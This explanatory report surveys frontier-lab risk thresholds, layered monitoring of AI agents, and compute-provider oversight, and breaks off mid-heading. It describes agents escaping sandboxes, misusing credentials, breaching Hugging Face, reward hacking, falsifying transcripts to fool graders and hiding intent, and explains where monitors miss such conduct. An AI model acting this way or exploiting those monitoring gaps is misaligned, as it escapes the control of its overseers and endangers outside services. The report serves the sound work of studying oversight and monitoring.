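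Anthropic has two thresholds that bear on control. One concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Because the threshold depends on use as well as ability, a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

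Anthropic's other threshold concerns automated research, and there are two ways to meet it. The first is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at baseline. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth, because the second year's growth compounds on the first.

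OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as a possible new challenge for human control. It sets a High level, at which a model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and a Critical level, at which AI research is fully automated or several times faster. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models.

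DeepMind comes closest to a threshold for undermining oversight. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, DeepMind assesses whether a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Its proposed first defence is an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. For models that could reason effectively in ways a monitor can't follow, DeepMind treats defences as unfinished research.

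| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Models that could replace all its researchers, or an AI-driven doubling of progress | High and Critical levels of self-improvement | Levels for accelerating and for automating research |
| Self-replication | No separate threshold | A research topic without a trigger | No separate threshold |
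| Undermining oversight | Threshold combines ability, access and reliance | A research topic without a trigger | Threshold for stealth and situational awareness |
| Main duty on crossing | Reporting, logging and security work; delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | A reviewed safety argument before release; for AI research, also before large internal deployments |

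None of the three developers has a standing threshold for self-replication, although it is perhaps the ability for which AISI has the clearest trend. Anthropic had one in 2023 but downgraded it in October 2024 to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it originally had in mind would justify stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework included autonomy among its tracked risks. In April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company added research on whether models can conceal abilities, evade safeguards, replicate or prevent shutdown. No score in this research obliges OpenAI to act.

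Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model posing "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026 with version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 2, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3 sets out the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other developers do. It separately makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

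Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models past its automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation that most worried the people who wanted a firm commitment to pause. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

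In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, one of whose complaints against Anthropic is that it abandoned its unilateral commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. GovAI, a research organisation, is more forgiving in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that nobody will follow in practice, though it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

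Anthropic tightened some other parts of the policy. It must now publish regular Risk Reports and get outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has also been able to demand a review. In July, however, Anthropic went from guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to the unredacted reports to guaranteeing it for at least 200 employees.

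The July revision also narrowed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools did much of the work but other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. This suits a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it is less suitable as a warning about human oversight, because staff can lose track of what their agents are doing even at a constant pace. At that pace, only full replacement of the researchers would meet the threshold, which seems late for such a warning.

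### Two thresholds reached in 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard for a developer to set itself because it lets uncertainty trigger safeguards. Twelve days later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and was preparing another version of its framework. OpenAI was therefore revising the framework after it had reason to think it had built the kind of model the framework was meant to cover.

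In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out had become difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration of research at less than twofold. METR, whose researchers had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it.

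METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the later evidence differently. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

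METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval extends well to either side of Anthropic's threshold of 2, so the estimate could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. The estimate also used the pace before October 2025 as its baseline, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to progress without significant help from AI.

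On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In early November it added that this had already happened. Anthropic based the 10 November determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. On 9 November it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

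Relying on a forecast is sensible because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast because, as Zinner notes, the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. The policy's minimum requirement for outside review applies when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any of its current models has. The company says it is "evaluating the implications". UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that the company does not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight, and is considering changing the policy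 to keep people in control. Tahiti Infos reports in *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* that Amodei has separately announced a six-week slowdown in the development of new models, to last until January. He said the slowdown was not a response to any incident, and the article does not connect it with the threshold.

### How a dangerous model could pass the tests

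Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes test results harder to interpret. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers usually look for it in a model's chain of thought, so they may miss cases where a model recognises a test without remarking on it. If awareness increases during training, a test that worked on an early version of a model may not work on the finished one. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real environment for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it took the real internet for a fake one.

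Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic therefore does not rely on tests alone. It also argues from its experience with earlier models, from how it trained the current ones, and from the monitoring and restrictions that would limit the harm if its judgement were wrong. This is better than trusting a single score, but some of these arguments could fail together, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass the tests and also make Anthropic's past experience look reassuring.

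Weak elicitation can hide an ability even when the model is not holding back. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it suitable tools, letting it reason at length, or letting it try several times and keeping the best result. A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and began tracking the gaps. Only seven of the twelve policies METR reviewed addressed full elicitation.

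A test also cannot measure further improvement once a model always passes it, so developers have to write harder tests or rely on judgement. Part of METR's evidence on Anthropic came from interviews and informal polls on the company's internal chat, in which users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Employees may be the best available judges of this, but they have to estimate how they would have worked without the tool, and it is hard to know how far off they are. In February, Anthropic responded to the shortage of conclusive tests by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold that would have required a similar analysis.

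Finally, the companies judge their own risk assessments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Its board and trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this review is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

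Outside reviewers have helped, within limits that Anthropic sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing. METR's researchers had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His argument is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any evidence about this threshold,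 so the public will probably have to take most of that evidence on trust.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators (outside examiners with near-employee access), and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Existing rules leave more to the companies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds, but each developer writes its own. The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but lets them choose where to set that tier.

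## Monitoring agents while they run

A capability test measures only what a model could do on the day of the test, so to catch an agent while it is misbehaving, a developer has to record what it does, read the record soon afterwards, and send the worrying parts to somebody who can stop it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes how the company now attempts this. OpenAI greatly expanded the system after the July break-in, so some of the monitoring described was not in place when the break-in happened.

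### One run, layer by layer

In a hypothetical run, a developer asks an agent to repair a program inside a sandbox that has no internet access, only an internal server for fetching software. A file the agent needs is missing. After an hour of trying other things, the agent finds a password in an old settings file, uses it to sign in to a second internal server that nobody had authorised it to use, and copies the missing file from there.

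The first trace is in the action log, which records each command the agent gives and each result it gets back. The sign-in appears there among several hundred similar commands. The log does not record whether the agent had permission, or what happened on the second server after the agent's session ended. The log is also useless if the agent can rewrite it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI's 2025 framework suggested recording agents' actions in a database that nobody can edit, but only as an example of a possible safeguard.

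Telemetry also records an agent's activity from outside its session. If the agent signs in to a server that its machine does not normally exchange data with, the server records the sign-in and network sensors record the connection. These records do not depend on anything the agent writes about itself, but they do not show why the connection was made and may not identify the agent. OpenAI reported that many jobs in its research environment shared a credential for the package server by design. A record of that credential being used could therefore have come from any of those jobs. In July, the company stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs.

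OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, along with tripwires. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a password that no legitimate job has any reason to use, so it should cause very few false alarms. However, it won't detect an agent that never comes across it.

The next step is a first automated check. OpenAI uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that need little compute and look for patterns in a model's internal activity rather than its words. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI sets these probes to catch as much as possible, even if they raise some false alarms. The company is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to the next layer of monitoring. Reinforcement learning on the most capable models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding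 agent, skip the probes and go straight to that layer.

At the next layer, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. In the invented run, it would have a fair chance of catching the problem, because it can compare the sign-in with the task, and the agent may have written that the password probably belonged to someone else. The chance would be lower if the developer had never written down which servers were off limits, just as the UK's AISI had not spelled out its own limits in July.

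For reinforcement learning and Codex, the reviewer checks each time the agent finishes a turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. Since a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A fast agent can still do a lot of damage in that time, so this kind of monitoring limits incidents more often than it prevents them.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up what the test was for, and run code in isolation to check the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security, which looks for events that need someone to intervene, and another for alignment, which looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Looking up the test's purpose is especially useful because, without it, a monitor that detects hacking cannot tell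 a successful hacking test from an escape.

For the most sensitive work, a further stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other telemetry and information from earlier incidents before the system decides whether to page a person. Urgent pages typically go out within 15 minutes of the first alert. The responder can ask colleagues what they intended, examine the affected machines and stop the job. But she starts with a case file that AI systems have selected and summarised, and she will probably never look at anything they left out.

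All these layers work best when a single run contains enough evidence to raise suspicion. The July incident was harder to detect because about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board. It isn't alarming for one agent to leave a stray file on a server, or for another to read it. Suppose one harmless run in a thousand leaves such a file. We would then expect about one file from 1,200 runs. Forty files would be very strong evidence that the runs were connected in some way, even though no single run would justify alerting anyone.

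Somebody therefore has to add up activity across runs. Shared machines are a good place to do this because they handle requests from many agents. The alert of 5 July was a crude example, since it came after the agents' combined traffic had overloaded a server. OpenAI's alignment reviewers also look for recurring patterns in reports from different cases. This should help with later cases of a known type, but if the reviewers compare only cases that an earlier layer flagged, they may never see activity that looks harmless in each individual run.

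### Why most alerts are false

A monitor can be very accurate and still produce alerts that are almost all false. Suppose a company has one million agent runs a day, and 10 of them are incidents. Its monitor catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. It will catch 9 incidents:

10 × 0.90 = 9

It will also flag about 1,000 harmless runs:

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Of the day's 1,009 alerts, 9 are real, or about one in 112. If each alert takes a person ten minutes to read, reading them all will take 168 hours. That is a day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts, most of whom will not see a real incident.

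A second reviewer could check only the 1,009 runs that the first monitor flagged. If it catches 95% of the incidents it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs, it passes on an average of 8.55 of the 9 incidents and 10 of the 1,000 false alerts. Nearly half of the runs that reach a person are then real incidents, and reading them all takes about three hours. However, the full system catches 85.5% of incidents instead of 90%.

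Before any review, the odds that a given run is an incident are about 1 to 100,000. The first monitor is 900 times as likely to flag an incident as a harmless run (0.90 ÷ 0.001), so its alert raises the odds to about 1 to 111. The second reviewer is 95 times as likely to flag an incident as a harmless run (0.95 ÷ 0.01), so if it also flags the run, the odds rise to about 1 to 1.2.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes independence. The second reviewer must be no more likely to flag a harmless run, or to miss an incident, because the first monitor flagged it. The 1% error rate must therefore hold for the thousand strange-looking harmless runs that reach the second reviewer, not just for harmless runs in general.

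That is optimistic, because both reviewers may be reading the same text and may even be versions of the same model. A harmless run that looks sinister to one will often look sinister to the other. If the second reviewer wrongly flags 20% of the false alerts it receives, it passes on 200 of them, and only about one in 24 of the remaining alerts is real. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it removes none of the false alerts. OpenAI therefore has good reason to give its later stages different evidence, such as network logs, as well as a second opinion on the transcript.

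| Monitoring | Incidents reaching a person | False alerts reaching a person | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second reviewer, independent errors | 8.55 | 10 | 46% |
| Second reviewer, wrongly flagging 20% of the first monitor's false alerts | 8.55 | 200 | 4% |
| Looser first monitor and two further reviewers, independent errors | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |

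The last row shows why a developer might choose an over-sensitive first layer. The first monitor catches 99% of incidents but wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, ten times as many as before. The second reviewer is unchanged, and a third catches 95% of the incidents that reach it and wrongly passes on 10% of the harmless runs. The person at the end still receives 10 false alerts but sees more of the real incidents. This takes more computing, because the second reviewer has to read about 10,000 runs a day instead of 1,000.

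An incident that the first monitor clears does not reach the later layers. In the original example, this happens once a day. If the second reviewer checked a random 5% of cleared runs, it would find one of these incidents about every three weeks. It would also check nearly 50,000 harmless runs a day and wrongly flag about 500 of them. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch individual incidents, but over time it can show which kinds the first monitor keeps missing.

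Long runs are more likely to trigger false alarms because the monitor checks them repeatedly. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check and 50 independent checks, a harmless run has about a 5% chance of triggering at least one alert (1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049). Developers that report a false-positive rate should therefore say whether it is per check or per run.

Few real figures are available, but Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests and found about 43 serious cases per million runs, which gives some idea of the base rate. Ordinary work would presumably produce fewer.

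OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, although it missed some subtle cases. It caught only 71% to 81% of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and those examples were all synthetic. According to the study, reviewers would face 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

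Two real alerts in five would be an excellent ratio for an incident monitor, but it is harder to achieve for escapes, which are rare, than for reward hacking, which is common. If the behaviour were a hundred times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, there would be roughly 150 false alarms for every real catch.

Reading transcripts carefully is also expensive. For its investigation of the July incident, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million fragments from the message board. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put METR's bill for AI analysis at roughly $400,000, or around $300 per transcript, ignoring the message board. At that price, reading a million runs a day would cost $300 million daily. The July transcripts were unusually long and METR examined them in unusual depth,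 but nobody could read every run that closely. METR also had to worry about whether the AI models reading the transcripts were reporting accurately on the agents.

### Why research runs had less monitoring

OpenAI was already using AI to read chains of thought before July. The company says that work focused on internal use of its coding agents, not on research jobs such as training and evaluation. It acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active on the hacking tests in which the July incident began.

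That seems backwards, since research jobs often use the newest models with the fewest restrictions. But it is understandable, because developers built much of their monitoring to stop customers from misusing a model. By January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both described systems that screen traffic with probes that use little compute and send suspicious cases to a larger model. Both systems were designed to catch people seeking dangerous help, not researchers testing their own company's model.

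Hacking tests also need to run without some safeguards. If a filter blocks every attempt to exploit a software flaw, the test measures the filter instead of the model. This is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks actions, but not a monitor that only reads them. Staff can easily confuse the two when they think of the whole setup as "production safeguards" that do not belong in research.

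Another reason was confidence in the sandbox. If an agent cannot reach anything important, reading all of its reasoning seems a waste of computing power, particularly during training, when a model attempts tasks millions of times. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company shifted a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems. Developers may also be reluctant to delay training for a review. OpenAI now avoids this delay by monitoring asynchronously, so training continues during the review.

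The July agents were poorly watched and also unusually likely to misbehave. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during hacking evaluations. In preliminary experiments, the model did this less than 1% as often with the standing instructions and surrounding software that Codex customers get as it did in the research setup.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, and some of the July agents were allowed far more reasoning than any customer can buy. A developer with a limited monitoring budget would therefore do well to monitor long research runs first, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI had done.

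In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute checked whether eight AI developers had published plans to control models used internally, in case those models turned out to be misaligned. It found no plan from seven of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and an early sketch without technical details from Google DeepMind.

### The replay of the July runs

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on the recorded behaviour of the July agents. In August, it concluded that the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. NDTV Profit reports that the October replay put the alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

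It is unclear which escape the "more than 30 hours" is measured from. OpenAI's technical report places the agents on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and the first disclosure of secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours later. The figure fits better with a later event on 9 July, when agents took control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes and one of them then found its own way past the network controls. If the replay measured from that event, the alert would have come more than a day after agents first got back onto the internet.

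OpenAI believes that, with this alert, its staff could have stepped in long before the agents reached any outside service, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This claim is hard to reconcile with an alert on 9 July, because agents had already reached outside websites by then. It is plausible if OpenAI meant only the break-in at Hugging Face.

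The replay has other limitations. OpenAI ran it itself, and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also built the present system after studying this incident, so the system may do less well against misbehaviour that OpenAI has not yet seen. The replay cannot test the human response, which in June was to let the run continue.

The second safeguard OpenAI tried on the July recordings was Codex's auto-review mode, in which another model examines actions that need extra permissions before they take effect. It can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI found, again in preliminary experiments, that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is more useful than an alert after the fact, because the action can still be stopped. But auto-review examines only actions that need extra permissions, and an agent that already holds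 a powerful credential may not need them.

A live case in September is better evidence than either replay. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to NDTV Profit. This is probably the 20 September run in California's complaint, since OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning afterwards and The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. If so, the new monitoring worked on an incident its designers had not studied in advance. But this is only one success, and nobody knows how many similar events the monitors missed that month.

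### What the monitors now cover

In August, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring chains of thought in every job where a model is connected to tools. By the end of October, it reported full coverage for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, including every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and other setting in which those models use tools. The company also monitors all internal Codex traffic. For models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, it monitors most but not all work.

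The difference between "every" and "most" could be important. OpenAI described the research model behind most of the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. But models of similar scale can differ in capability, so the public cannot tell which tier the research model would belong to. If it belonged to the lower tier, the promise of complete coverage would not apply to it, even though its actions made that promise necessary.

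OpenAI has adapted the system for selected outside uses of its most capable models. Because of technical limits and privacy requirements, the system does not routinely send flagged cases from these uses to OpenAI staff. In some products, it can pause a conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, who know what the agent was allowed to do. This only helps if the customer has a security team and someone on it reads the alerts.

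Anthropic's promises are less specific. According to the Future of Life Institute, its 2025 policy committed it to making a case for safety once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers. The case was to explain how Anthropic had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Monitoring was one possible measure, but this commitment did not require the company to monitor any particular share of its runs.

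Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and the new one ties logging and security duties to its automated-research threshold. The company's main public response to the July incident on detection was a review of old hacking tests. That review does not show how quickly Anthropic would notice the next break-in.

Apollo Research now regards AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, as the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators separately test a developer's claims that its monitors cover every internal setting, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the developer can trust the monitors themselves.

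OpenAI has answered the first question fairly clearly and has answered the second with a replay. There is less information on the third. A monitor derived from the same models as the agents it watches may share their blind spots, which would also undermine the independence assumption in the base-rate example. Outside evaluators found weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July and have not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

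### How far to trust written reasoning

Much of this monitoring depends on models writing down what they intend to do, which they often do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models planning to subvert a task would write things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought, and that a second model could read the text and flag the misbehaviour. Spotting it there is far easier than finding it in thousands of lines of code.

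In the same work, researchers penalised a model during training for having such thoughts. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the model learned to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, even though this may leave it unfit to show to users.

OpenAI's current system follows this advice. When a monitor flags an attempt during reinforcement learning, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. This gives the model no incentive to hide its reasoning from the monitor, but the model may still be rewarded for misbehaving. OpenAI plans to discourage bad behaviour with separate reward models, which will work only if training with them does not also lead agents to hide their reasoning.

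The July transcripts show that written reasoning is useful but should be read with care. In their chains of thought, the models were very open about trying to deceive automated graders, and OpenAI had not found that any of these attempts affected its monitors' logs. However, *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that METR judged about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to contain passages the agents had successfully falsified. All of these falsifications were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

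OpenAI and METR may have been describing different sets of records. METR also reported that the agents falsified passages to fool a scorer they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, so these passages are not evidence of a plot against human investigators. Still, a transcript that an agent can edit is weak evidence on its own, and investigators should compare it with records from machines the agent could not access.

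A model might also reveal less without intending to hide anything. *Monitorability* is the extent to which an observer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, the accompanying document reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. OpenAI warned that similar declines in later generations would probably soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

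A decline of this kind might not be visible in the daily count of alerts. In the base-rate example, if the first monitor's catch rate fell from 90% to 60% because the agents' reasoning had become less informative, the number of alerts would fall only from 1,009 to 1,006. A developer can notice the difference only by testing its monitors on cases where it already knows the answer. OpenAI does this with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic.

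Part of the decline may come from how developers build their models. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before producing each token of their chain of thought. This seems to make them more capable, but less of their thinking may appear in the chain of thought. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about keeping models' reasoning legible. The company denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and the researchers dispute its account.

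OpenAI has responded to the worry about Astra by saying that chain-of-thought monitoring is one of several layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, places monitoring alongside alignment training, sandboxing and safeguards that block dangerous actions. This answer is incomplete but reasonable, since a network sensor will record an unexpected connection whatever the agent's reasoning was, and most of the alerts in the summer's incidents came from ordinary security tools.

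But the layers are not fully independent, because some of them rely on readable chains of thought. OpenAI's AI reviewer and its investigating agents both use the chain of thought, so both would work less well if it became less informative. The alignment layer would suffer too, because OpenAI relied on chains of thought to discover that its models had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings during training. Without readable reasoning, the company might still have seen that agents broke into a server, but would have had much more trouble working out why and preventing the next attempt. Sandboxing does not depend on the chain of thought, but it is the layer that failed in July.

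Activation probes are the most obvious alternative, since they do not rely on what a model writes. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). The result is relevant because reward hacking was central to the July incident, but it does not show that probes would recognise other kinds of misbehaviour. Henry notes that, as of December 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers considered most techniques for reading a model's internals too weak for long, complicated agent runs. OpenAI has not settled the question for its own probes, and it sends its most sensitive work straight to a reviewer that reads what the agent wrote and did.

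## What compute providers know about their customers and workloads

A compute provider usually has to judge its customers without reading their models' outputs. Nearly everything it knows about a customer comes from renting out hardware, keeping it running and billing for it.

### What the provider's records contain

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers collect, based on privacy policies and conversations with large and small companies. Providers know who opened an account, or at least who claims to have. They have names, addresses, card or bank details, and the IP addresses and devices customers log in from. For billing, they record which hardware a customer rented and for how many chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). To maintain their machines, they measure power use, and traffic both between machines and to and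 from the internet. Some also record how heavily each chip and its memory are used.

Records that a provider produces itself, such as its count of the chips a customer rented, are more trustworthy than information the customer supplies, such as a name, which could be false.

Providers generally design their services so that they can't inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. Their contracts leave customers in charge of their own software, and customers can encrypt what they store and send. Some providers also sell confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the provider even while a program is using it. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit what a provider may do with personal data, including much of the account information.

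To the provider, an agent tidying a database may therefore look much like one deleting it, because both show up as a few busy processors and some traffic to a storage server. The provider's records are more useful for identifying who was responsible. In July, Hugging Face had traces of its intruder but did not know who it was. When an intruder works from rented machines, the provider can often match an internet address and a time to an account. Heim and colleagues list this kind of attribution among the main reasons to keep records.

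### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have long had to verify who is behind an account, both before and while serving the customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require the same of companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

Under their scheme, a customer approaching a set amount of computing would give the provider its company registration, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. It would also describe in general terms what the computing was for. The provider would check these answers against government registries, watch for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose, and report customers that met the government's definition of high risk. A request for far more computing than developers typically use for the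 leading models could be a reason for suspicion.

The banks' experience suggests that a scheme like this needs enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to file far more reports and customers to try more often to avoid being reported.

Egan and Heim dealt with AI agents in a footnote. They wrote that a model behaving like a computer worm might try to rent machines for copies of itself, so they wanted providers to confirm that anyone renting computing power was a legitimate legal entity. This check could stop an agent from opening a large account of its own, but it would not help with an agent already working under a customer's account. The agents in the main 2026 cases started out in tests or training runs for OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI, all of which would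 have passed the check.

The following year, Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for providers, as intermediaries between developers and regulators. If a developer told a regulator that it was training several small models, the provider would compare that statement with the developer's hardware use, ask about any discrepancy, and refer the case to the regulator if the explanation was poor. The provider could also slow or cut off the developer's access. The regulator would learn of the discrepancy without seeing the developer's code.

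### Telling training from other work

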